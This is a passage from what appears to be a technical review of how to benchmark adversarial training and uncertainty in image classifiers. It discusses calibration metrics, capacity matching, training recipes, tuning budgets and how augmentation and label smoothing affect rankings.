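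Calibration can differ more between two transformers than between a transformer and a convolutional network. Pinto and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on clean ImageNet images. It was 1.4% for the transformer ViT-B/16, 8.4% for the transformer Swin-B, and 2.9% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. The architectures differed less in how well their confidence ranked likely errors. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 100, the large versions of ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin all scored between 72 and 77.

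In the largest of these surveys, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) evaluated 523 public ImageNet classifiers. They measured calibration with ECE and error ranking with failure-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A group of ViTs did best on both, with an AUROC of up to 88.5%.

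EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, is more accurate over all images than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But no confidence threshold raises EfficientNet's accuracy on accepted images above 95%, whereas the ViT exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images. Of the two, only the ViT is therefore usable for someone who needs accuracy above 95%.

Other ViTs in the survey, trained differently, lack this advantage, even though some had similar amounts of data and strong augmentation. Galil and colleagues could not identify the cause. Architecture and training evidently interact, so a result for one ViT may not hold for others.

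The relation between AUROC and ECE also depends on the family. Among 33 ResNets, models with better error ranking tended to be better calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between the two metrics. Among 28 models of the transformer family XCiT, the correlation was +0.76, so those with better ranking were usually worse calibrated. Larger XCiTs had better calibration but worse error ranking, while the reverse was true in DLA, a convolutional family. Over all 523 models, the correlation between size and ECE was close to zero because the trends within families cancelled out.

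Temperature scaling improved error ranking for most of these models but had little effect in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiment. It may reorder predictions more here because there are 1,000 classes instead of 100. The order of the families still stayed much the same.

Reported ECEs for ConvNeXt also differ between papers. Pinto and colleagues measured 2.3% for a ConvNeXt with 86.3% accuracy. The more recent *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), which finds that current models tend to be underconfident, reports 9.4% for a ConvNeXt with 86.2% accuracy. The two papers probably used different trained versions, so an ECE from another paper is a poor baseline even when the architecture has the same name and the accuracy is almost identical.

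### Matching capacity

When a benchmark compares different networks, its designer has to decide what "the same size" means. The usual measure is the number of parameters, which is easy to count, but networks with similar numbers of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 both have a little over 300 million parameters, yet Pinto and colleagues report about 61 billion operations per image for the first and 15 billion for the second. ViT-L/16 divides a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches and ViT-L/32 divides it into 49. Each network applies the same weights to every patch, so ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation.

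Parameter count is also a poor guide to performance across families. The largest BiT has 936 million parameters, more than ten times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but does worse on almost every test. Hesse and colleagues defend using parameter count in large surveys because parameters, memory and operations all have rank correlations above 0.85 with each other across their 326 models. Parameter count is therefore good enough for averages over many models, but it can fail for a particular pair, as it does for the two ViTs.

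Matching networks by operations is fairer to a user with a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't show how each network uses those operations. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of design choices on more than 1,200 networks drawn from three "supernets", large networks whose parts can each run as a smaller one. For half of the sample, they varied one design factor at a time. Adding layers to the last stage improved robustness to attacks, while enlarging the input image reduced it. Two networks that need the same number of operations could therefore differ in robustness because one is deeper and the other takes larger images.

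The threat model may explain the effect of resolution. Going from 224 to 260 pixels per side increases the number of colour values from 150,528 to 202,800. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change each value by the full amount, so the largest possible change grows by 16% in $\ell_2$ distance. An $\ell_2$ limit, however, stays the same as the image grows. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that larger EfficientNets, which also take larger inputs, were less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks.

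The third option is to match clean accuracy, so that a robustness gap doesn't merely reflect a better classifier. Matching accuracy instead of parameter count can more than halve the measured gap. After 300 epochs, Bai and colleagues found a gap of 7.5 points on ImageNet-C between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which have similar parameter counts but clean accuracies of 79.9% and 78.1%. The gap was only 3.0 points between DeiT-S and ResNet-101, which has a clean accuracy of 80.2%. But ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S, so this comparison doesn't account for the transformer's greater efficiency.

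If networks are matched by clean accuracy, it should be their accuracy after ordinary training. Clean accuracy after adversarial training is one of the results, and an objective such as TRADES can trade it for robustness through a coefficient. Selecting networks by their accuracy after adversarial training would therefore remove part of the effect under study.

Networks matched on two measures can still differ in robustness. In RobustART, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy, but they scored 36.6% and 23.7% under a PGD attack with a limit of half a colour level. A paper that compares networks should report parameters, operations, input size and clean accuracy, and state which of them it matched.

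A benchmark of objectives avoids most of this by using the same network for every method, but some methods, such as TRADES-EMFF, add parts to the network. If these parts add much capacity, the baseline needs a similar increase before any gain can be credited to the method.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the network

Results from one network may not hold for other sizes of the same architecture. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered ViT-S's ImageNet-C score from 32.0 to 27.8 but raised ViT-B's from 34.3 to 36.6. Testing only one size would therefore give the wrong direction of the effect on corruption robustness for the other. However, each score comes from a single model, and most of the ordinarily trained models came from other teams, so differences in training recipe may contribute. Repeating the comparison at two capacities, with a fixed recipe and several seeds, would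 show whether the reversal is real.

The test is simple for two methods, A and B. Take A's lead over B on the large network and subtract its lead on the small one:

$$\Delta = (A_{\text{large}} - B_{\text{large}}) - (A_{\text{small}} - B_{\text{small}})$$

If the lead doesn't depend on the network, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. With $s$ seeds per combination and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the standard error of $\Delta$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt{s}$. For $\sigma = 0.3$ points and three seeds, the standard error is 0.35 points, so $\Delta$ has to exceed about 0.8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

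Suppose that A scores 55.0% and B 53.6% on the large network, while A scores 49.5% and B 49.9% on the small one. Then $\Delta = 1.4 - (-0.4) = 1.8$, so the lead clearly depends on the network. But B's lead of 0.4 points on the small network could be chance, because it has a standard error of 0.24 and would need to reach about 0.6 points to show that the ranking reverses. The data support the claim that A is better on the large network and that its advantage shrinks or disappears on the small one.

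Seven methods form 21 pairs, and about one of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the network made no difference. Such a benchmark needs either a correction for multiple comparisons or an overall test of the interaction between method and network (a two-way analysis of variance) before examining individual pairs.

The choice of networks also limits the conclusion. Sournac and colleagues used two networks that differ greatly in size, but both are convolutional networks of the ResNet type. Agreement between them is evidence that a ranking holds across capacities. Testing whether it also holds for transformers would require adding one to the comparison.

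## Fixing the training recipe

Two teams can train the same network with the same loss and still get robust accuracies several percentage points apart because their training recipes differ. A recipe includes the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, and the learning rate, which scales those updates. It also includes the number of epochs (passes through the training images) and the rule for choosing which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to test. In adversarial training, changing any of these can shift robust accuracy by more than the one or two points that usually separate two losses.

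### Early stopping

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error rate on test images under a 10-step PGD attack reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, the same kind of overfitting raised the error rate from 62.7% to 85.5%.

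TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, the error rate rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, while the usual AT baseline came from the end of training. When Rice and colleagues used the best checkpoint for AT as well, its error rate was 42.3%, lower than the 43.4% published for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all recent improvements on AT.

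That conclusion was too strong for TRADES. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trained networks with TRADES and AT, using early stopping and the same recipe for both. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy and AT reached 50.8%. Rice and colleagues had compared their own AT network with a published TRADES result, and the two networks were trained with different weight decay.

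### Weight decay and other settings

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which limits overfitting. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and the batch size (the number of images per update) ranged from 32 to 256. Only two methods, TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of adversarial training, stopped training early.

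To measure the effect of each setting, Pang and colleagues changed them one at a time from a single adversarial training recipe. The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the recipe | Network | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WideResNet-34-10 | −7.15 | −5.76 |
| Optimiser from SGD to AdamW | ResNet-18 | −7.00 | −6.12 |
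| Batch size from 128 to 512, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10 | −6.43 | not reported |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, learning rate × 4 | WideResNet-34-10 | −1.11 | not reported |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Learning rate raised gradually over first 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The change in weight decay lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a reader who checks only clean accuracy would miss the problem. The AdamW result is less general than it looks, because Pang and colleagues tried that optimiser with a single learning rate. The two batch-size rows show that the learning rate matters, since most of the drop disappears when it increases with the batch size.

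Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES with two of these weight decays. The scores below are for WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack.

| Objective | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads by 2.2 points in one column and by 1.6 in the other. But Zhang and colleagues published TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for AT. When each objective uses its published weight decay, AT leads by 1.3 points. The matched comparisons agree much more closely. TRADES leads by 1.1 points in the experiment by Gowal and colleagues and by 1.3 in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues.

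### One recipe for 21 methods

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) applied one recipe to 21 versions of adversarial training. Most are "fast" methods, which replace the many PGD steps with one gradient step or another shortcut. Every method used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasted 100 epochs with the same optimiser, weight decay, schedule and basic augmentation, and without external or synthetic images. Each method was trained with three seeds.

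The recipe also includes weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy $\theta'$ of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The final test uses only the copy. Pan and Yao set $\tau = 0.9995$, which averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\tau) = 2{,}000$ updates, or about five epochs.

They write that every method uses weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network to assign less than full confidence to the true class. Yet their CIFAR-10 results have two rows for AT. "PGD-AT" scores 44.33% under AutoAttack, and "PGD-AT-WA", the version with weight averaging, scores 50.49%. The two rows cannot both follow the stated recipe unless they differ in some way the paper does not mention.

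PGD-AT seems to lack the averaged copy of the weights, because it used 1.30 GB of memory, while PGD-AT-WA and the simplest single-step methods used 1.39 GB. The gap between PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA is almost the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which is consistent with extra copies of the weights, since their size hardly depends on the images. The paper doesn't state whether PGD-AT has label smoothing.

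Averaging alone probably doesn't explain a 6.2-point gap, since Gowal and colleagues gained only 1.4 points from it. The PGD-AT result is also weak, since Pang and colleagues got 48.5% from a ResNet-18 with neither averaging nor label smoothing. The lack of label smoothing would explain little, because smoothing of the same strength (0.4) added only 0.3 points in their test.

The learning rate schedule may explain more. Pan and Yao change the learning rate smoothly, whereas the AT recipes of Rice and colleagues and of Gowal and colleagues lower it in sudden steps. Without weight averaging, Gowal and colleagues lost 3.3 points when they replaced the steps with a smooth cosine curve. If averaging recovers much of that loss, it would add more in this benchmark than elsewhere. Pan and Yao could test this by running AT with a stepped schedule.

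The main result depends on whether the baseline is PGD-AT or PGD-AT-WA. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 other methods beat PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but none beats PGD-AT-WA. The other methods' memory use is consistent with averaging, so PGD-AT-WA is the fairer baseline. The abstract's claim that single-step methods "match or surpass" PGD-AT therefore needs qualification. The time saving is better supported, since NuAT reached 50.10% in 42% of PGD-AT-WA's training time.

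### When a shared technique favours one method

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method gets them. This is right if the technique adds the same amount $t$ to each score, since

$$(A+t)-(B+t)=A-B.$$

If it adds $t_A$ to one method and $t_B$ to the other, the gap changes by $t_A-t_B$, and the ranking can reverse.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES and two kinds of augmentation. Pad-and-crop shifts the image by a few pixels, and CutMix pastes part of another image into it.

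| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 53.7% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5.0 |

Pad-and-crop leads CutMix by 1.2 points without averaging, but CutMix leads by 3.1 points when both use the same averaging. A benchmark that reported only one column would treat both methods equally, but its ranking would depend on which column it reported.

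Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy falls late in training, so weight averaging mixes good weights with worse ones. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level, while the images the network gets wrong keep changing. When three snapshots from one CutMix run were tested on 10,000 images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not make. Averaging their weights works somewhat like combining the predictions of several networks.

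The choice of decay rate $\tau$ can also favour one row over another. Pad-and-crop did best at 0.9925, which averages over about 130 updates, while CutMix kept improving with longer averages. The best $\tau$ could also differ between two objectives if one overfits more than the other, and the methods in the FastAT benchmark differ greatly in how stable their training is.

Testing for this interaction takes little extra compute. The averaged weights do not influence training, so one run produces both them and the ordinary weights, and the benchmark only has to evaluate both. Label smoothing needs separate training runs because it changes the loss. It also changes the network's confidence, which makes it a poor default in a benchmark of uncertainty.

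### Extra and synthetic images

Adding training images can raise robust accuracy more than any common change to the training objective, and it strongly affects the RobustBench ranking. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 web images, labelled by a conventional classifier, to adversarial training (AT), robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points.

Giving every method the same additional images removes the direct advantage, but the images can still help some methods more than others. Gowal and colleagues also tested MART, an objective that gives more weight to misclassified images. It beat AT by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 alone and trailed it by 0.2 points with the web images. That deficit is within the run-to-run noise of about 0.25 points, so the data show that MART's lead disappears, but not that AT becomes better. Rebuffi and colleagues found a clearer reversal with WideResNet-28-10, where CutMix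 went from leading pad-and-crop to trailing it by 1.0 point once they added 500,000 images.

The number of images does not fully describe the data either. Gowal and colleagues selected a new set of 500,000 web images with a different classifier and gained another 0.7 points. Doubling that set to a million lowered the score by 0.2 points. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images from one generator into ten equal groups by how closely they resembled real ones. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points depending on which group was added to the training set.

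Pan and Yao ban all such data because of confounding and because large synthetic datasets may make robustness scores too optimistic. Their evidence for the second reason comes from *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper they wrote with two others. The paper found that synthetic datasets resemble the CIFAR test images more closely than the original training images do, and that the test images with the closest synthetic matches gained the most robustness. Training on only the most similar synthetic images, for example the closest 1%, could give about as much robustness as training on the full set.

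These results show that similarity matters, but they don't establish how much of the gain is false. A generator that produces hundreds of millions of images will produce some that resemble almost any ordinary photograph of the ten classes. If its images resemble new photographs equally well, users get the same gain that the benchmark measures. The 1% experiment also uses the test set to choose the training images, so its result is weak evidence of how a model trained on that 1% would perform on other pictures. A better test would be to train a model on the full synthetic set and compare the gain on the old test images with the gain on newly collected ones.

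A benchmark of objectives needs equal data however this dispute is settled, so the case for the ban still holds. But the ban limits the result to small-data training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that early stopping helps when training uses no generated images but makes little difference when it uses 20 million. An objective that helps mainly by reducing overfitting might therefore lose its advantage when data are plentiful.

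### Identical settings or equal tuning

The simplest way to match recipes is to give every method identical hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. Pan and Yao do this, as do Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for ImageNet. But Mao and colleagues use one basic recipe for convolutional networks (90 epochs of SGD) and another for transformers (300 epochs of AdamW), so they accept that identical settings can be unfair across architectures. Identical settings can also be unfair across objectives.

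Identical settings favour the method they suit, which is often the one they were first tuned for. NuAT, the fast method that came closest to PGD-AT-WA on CIFAR-10, fell to 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, about half of PGD-AT-WA's score. Pan and Yao treat this as instability, but it could equally mean that NuAT needs different settings on that dataset. A benchmark with one recipe can't distinguish these explanations. The results also include LIET, a fast method that Pan and Yao developed with colleagues, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a competitor's.

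The alternative is to spend equal effort on tuning each method. An experiment by Gowal and colleagues shows the effect of tuning only one side of a comparison. They varied the perturbation limit during training and always tested at 8/255.

| Tuning of the training limit | AT | TRADES | TRADES lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tuned | 50.8% | 51.9% | 1.1 |
| Only AT tuned | 51.8% | 51.9% | 0.1 |
| Both tuned | 51.8% | 52.8% | 1.0 |

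Tuning only AT could make the two objectives look equal. The opposite mistake, tuning only the new method, is more common. Copying each method's recommended settings doesn't solve the problem, because the developers may have put very different amounts of effort into finding them.

Training with identical settings shows what happens when someone replaces the loss in an existing recipe and changes nothing else. Tuning each loss equally shows which one does better when used well, and that is usually what a claim about a better objective means. A benchmark can report both results if every method's search includes the shared recipe.

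### A procedure for equal tuning

1. **Set aside validation images before any training.** Use the same ones for every method, and make all choices on them. A set of 1,000 is enough to detect severe overfitting: Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint with 1,000 images and got a test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. It is too small for choosing between close settings, because an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. With 5,000 images, this falls to 0.7, at the cost of a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the benchmark allows synthetic images, the generator must not have trained on the validation images.

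2. **Fix the search budget in advance.** Decide which settings may vary and over what range. Learning rate and weight decay are good candidates for every method, together with the method's own coefficients, such as the weight of the second term in TRADES. Then give each method the same number of trials. More trials produce higher scores even when nothing improves. If ten settings are equally good and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of the ten will be about 0.35 points above the average.

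3. **Limit the cost openly.** For the design with seven methods, two datasets and two networks, ten trials per method in each combination take 280 training runs. Repeating the search for all four augmentations would take 1,120. Most teams will have to tune with one augmentation and assume that the settings carry over. They should state that assumption and check it for at least the two leading methods.

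4. **Use one checkpoint rule.** Specify the attack, how often it runs, and whether it tests the ordinary or the averaged weights. A weak attack can select the wrong checkpoint. One large MART network scored 71.1% under PGD-20 but only 60.6% under the stronger attacks used by Gowal and colleagues. Running a stronger attack on the few best checkpoints reduces this risk. The results should also include the final checkpoint, so that readers can see which methods depend on stopping early.

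5. **Train again with new seeds.** After choosing the settings, run every method the same number of times and report the average on the test set. Gowal and colleagues averaged ten runs for their AT baseline but reported the better of two for most other settings, as judged on validation images. That gives the other settings a slight advantage, probably no more than 0.15 points.

6. **Count all the computation.** Report training time, memory and hardware, and include the search. Ten trials of PGD-AT-WA take as long as 24 trials of NuAT, so an equal number of trials and an equal amount of time are different budgets. Equal trials suit a question about the best objective, and equal time suits a question about efficiency. More time does not always help: when Gowal and colleagues trained AT for 400 epochs instead of 200, robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 50.2%, even with early stopping.

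## Choosing the augmentation pipelines

Augmentation randomly changes each training image every time it is used, so that the network learns to ignore those changes. It is part of the training recipe, but it needs a separate decision because an augmentation can resemble the corruptions used for testing and can affect a network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

### What the four pipelines do to an image

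The descriptions below give the usual CIFAR-10 settings of the four pipelines in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues.

Basic adds a black border four pixels wide around the 32 × 32 image, crops a random 32 × 32 window from the result, and mirrors it half of the time. The window has 9 × 9 possible positions, so each image has 162 versions, all of which look much like the original.

Cutout adds one step, which blanks out a square, usually 16 pixels wide, around a random point. The square covers a quarter of the image, or less if it extends past the edge. A network that recognises dogs only by their heads fails whenever the square hides the head, so training pushes it to use the rest of the body too.

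AutoAugment uses a list of 25 pairs of operations, such as rotating the image and then raising its contrast. A search algorithm produced the list by training small networks with many candidates and keeping those with the highest validation accuracy. For each image, the pipeline picks one pair at random and applies each operation with a listed probability and strength. The original recipe then applies Cutout, so two implementations called AutoAugment can differ in whether they include it.

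AugMix blends several altered copies of an image:

1. Make three copies and apply a random chain of one to three operations to each.
2. Average the copies with random weights $w_i$ that add up to one.
3. Blend the average with the original image $x$ in a random proportion $m$:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{op}_i(x)$$

Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 in the original and 200, 60 and 120 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 142. If $m = 0.4$, the final value is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 142 ≈ 133. The original stays in the blend, so the object usually remains recognisable even if one chain distorts it badly.

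The full AugMix method also adds a loss term that penalises the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the same image. This term is part of the training objective, so a benchmark that compares training objectives should leave it out. Sournac and colleagues list no coefficient for it, so they probably used only the blended images.

In adversarial training, the attack starts from the augmented image.

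### Overlap with the corruption test

Training augmentations can overlap with the test corruptions even when the exact corruptions are left out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with several simple augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric changes such as shifts helped a great deal, but colour changes didn't. The augmentations overlaid several altered copies of the image, and an image overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

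To measure such resemblance, Mintun and Kirillov's team used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. They recorded how much each transformation $t$ shifts that layer's output, averaged over 100 images, and called the result $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from the scheme and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. They took the minimum because a few close examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

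They then trained with all 512 subsets of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions they don't resemble. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruption types and kept the ten that differed most from those in CIFAR-10-C. They set the severities so that a network trained with default augmentation made about as many errors on the new set, CIFAR-10-C̄ ("C-bar"), as on CIFAR-10-C. Patch Gaussian, in the table below, adds noise to a square patch of the image.

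| Augmentation | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C̄ | Gain over default, old set | Gain over default, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.0% | 27.1% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 |

Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 2.4 points on the old set but loses to it by 2.8 points on the new one. AugMix leads on both sets and keeps about 70% of its gain on the new one. The change is even sharper on ImageNet. Patch Gaussian and AugMix almost tie on ImageNet-C, with errors of 49.3% and 49.2%, but their errors on the new ImageNet set are 56.6% and 52.4%, compared with 57.7% for default augmentation.

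Mintun and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. Three of them did better on the new corruptions than on the old, so the new set isn't simply harder. But results on the new set depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten ImageNet corruptions, AutoAugment has an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, almost the same as the default's 57.4%. The paper therefore recommends splitting corruption types into a validation set and a test set that don't resemble each other. A benchmark designer could then choose pipelines using the validation set and report results on the test set.

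All of these networks had ordinary training, but AugMix helped much less in the adversarially trained networks of Sournac and colleagues. Averaged over their six baselines with WideResNet-34-10, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 76.2% to 76.6%. It reduced the drop from clean to corrupted images from 8.8 points to 6.8, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. AutoAugment did better, at 78.2%, but its operations include contrast changes, and contrast is one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. A benchmark that uses both AutoAugment and CIFAR-10-C should remove the contrast operation or declare the overlap.

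As with weight averaging, giving every method the same augmentation pipeline doesn't cancel the pipeline's effect, because the methods respond to it differently. Switching from Basic to AutoAugment raised the corruption accuracy of TRADES-EMFF from 76.0% to 81.4%, while that of AT barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.7%. The six baselines are within 0.8 points of each other with Basic but span 6.2 points with AutoAugment. Overlap between the augmentations and the test corruptions can explain only part of this, since TRADES-EMFF also gained 3.9 points on clean images.

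### Soft labels and confidence

The four pipelines leave the label alone. Mixup and label smoothing change it, and so they act directly on confidence. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a cat and a dog has the target "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix also divides the label, according to the area of the pasted piece. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and spreads a share $\alpha$ of the label evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the true class falls from 1 to 0.91 and every other target rises from 0 to 0.01.

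Label smoothing can improve calibration because it lowers the confidence of networks, which are usually overconfident. But it also makes confidence less reliable for separating correct predictions from errors. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet and varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks had to classify every image. When at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost no images.

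Xia and colleagues also tested the networks on a mixture of 40,000 photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The table gives the error rate among the most confident 10% of predictions, computed from their error counts.

| Label smoothing $\alpha$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

It may seem odd that smoothing changes the ranking at all, since it softens every target by the same rule. If a network fitted every image equally well, the order would indeed stay the same. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the loss with and without smoothing. Let $q$ be the true probability that the predicted class is correct. For the largest logit, the two gradients differ by

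$$\alpha\left(q - \tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the extra push is 0.08 for $q = 0.9$ but only 0.02 for $q = 0.3$. If two predictions start with equal confidence, the one more likely to be wrong therefore ends up with higher confidence.

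Logit normalisation can repair much of this after training. In its simplest form, it divides the logits by their $p$-norm and uses the largest result as the confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 6, 4 and 3, but with $p = 2$ the normalised confidences are 0.87 and 0.77. In smoothed networks, the largest logit tends to be higher for errors than for correct predictions with the same softmax probability, so normalisation ranks the errors lower. It greatly improved the smoothed networks of Xia and colleagues but made little difference to those trained without smoothing. If only one of two methods uses smoothing, the choice of uncertainty score can therefore decide which one looks better.

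Smoothing may also help explain why some very accurate networks in the survey by Galil and colleagues, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL, ranked their errors badly. Xia and colleagues found that many of these networks were trained with smoothing, and they say the EfficientNet-V2 paper used it without mentioning it. They didn't study adversarially trained networks, so the size of the effect under attack is unknown. They also didn't test mixup, but they cite earlier evidence that it can also harm selective classification.

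Soft labels can also worsen the calibration of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) added mixup to three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose every time, but calibration worsened, even though mixup and ensembling each improve calibration when used alone.

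Mixup and ensembling both lower confidence. When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its highest class probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members disagree about the top class. This helps when the networks are overconfident, but mixup had already made the single networks underconfident, and averaging made the ensemble even more underconfident. Label smoothing had the same effect on CIFAR-10 ensembles, especially at $\alpha \ge 0.2$. On ImageNet, mixup raised calibration error only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

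Wen and colleagues fixed the problem by turning mixup off for any class where validation accuracy exceeded average confidence. For one kind of ensemble, this reduced calibration error more than fivefold compared with ordinary mixup. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports that ensembles become more accurate and better calibrated when each member trains with a different augmentation, provided that some images stay unaugmented. The problem therefore seems to come from the soft labels rather than from augmentation in general.

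### A ranking that changes with the pipeline

An augmentation pipeline that preserves the labels can still change how methods rank on uncertainty. The table below gives AUGRC for the six baselines of Sournac and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Each score is the average of the results on clean images and on images attacked with AutoAttack, and lower is better. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over three seeds.

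| Method | Basic | Cutout | AutoAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 7.56 ± 0.33 | 7.64 ± 0.16 | 8.25 ± 0.30 | 7.93 ± 0.08 |
| AT-AWP | 7.30 ± 0.26 | 8.12 ± 0.18 | 8.26 ± 0.10 | 8.41 ± 0.28 |
| TRADES | 8.32 ± 0.03 | 7.89 ± 0.11 | 7.88 ± 0.04 | 9.85 ± 1.40 |
| TRADES-AWP | 7.42 ± 0.36 | 7.37 ± 0.10 | 7.46 ± 0.08 | 8.45 ± 0.16 |
| IKL-AT | 7.38 ± 0.09 | 8.43 ± 0.04 | 7.72 ± 0.11 | 8.46 ± 0.03 |
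| TRADES-EMFF | 8.85 ± 0.13 | 7.98 ± 0.05 | 7.83 ± 0.09 | 9.38 ± 0.17 |

AT-AWP ranks first and IKL-AT second with the Basic pipeline, but with Cutout they drop to fifth and last. Over three runs per pipeline, AT-AWP's score worsens by 0.82 (standard error about 0.18) and IKL-AT's by 1.05 (about 0.06). Both changes are much too large to be seed noise.

The ranks are less certain than the changes. With Basic, only 0.26 points separate the first four methods, and AT-AWP's lead of 0.08 over IKL-AT has a standard error of 0.16. With Cutout, AT-AWP is fifth but nearly tied with TRADES-EMFF and TRADES. The clearest reversal is between IKL-AT and TRADES. IKL-AT leads by 0.94 with Basic and trails by 0.54 with Cutout, and each gap is at least eight times its standard error.

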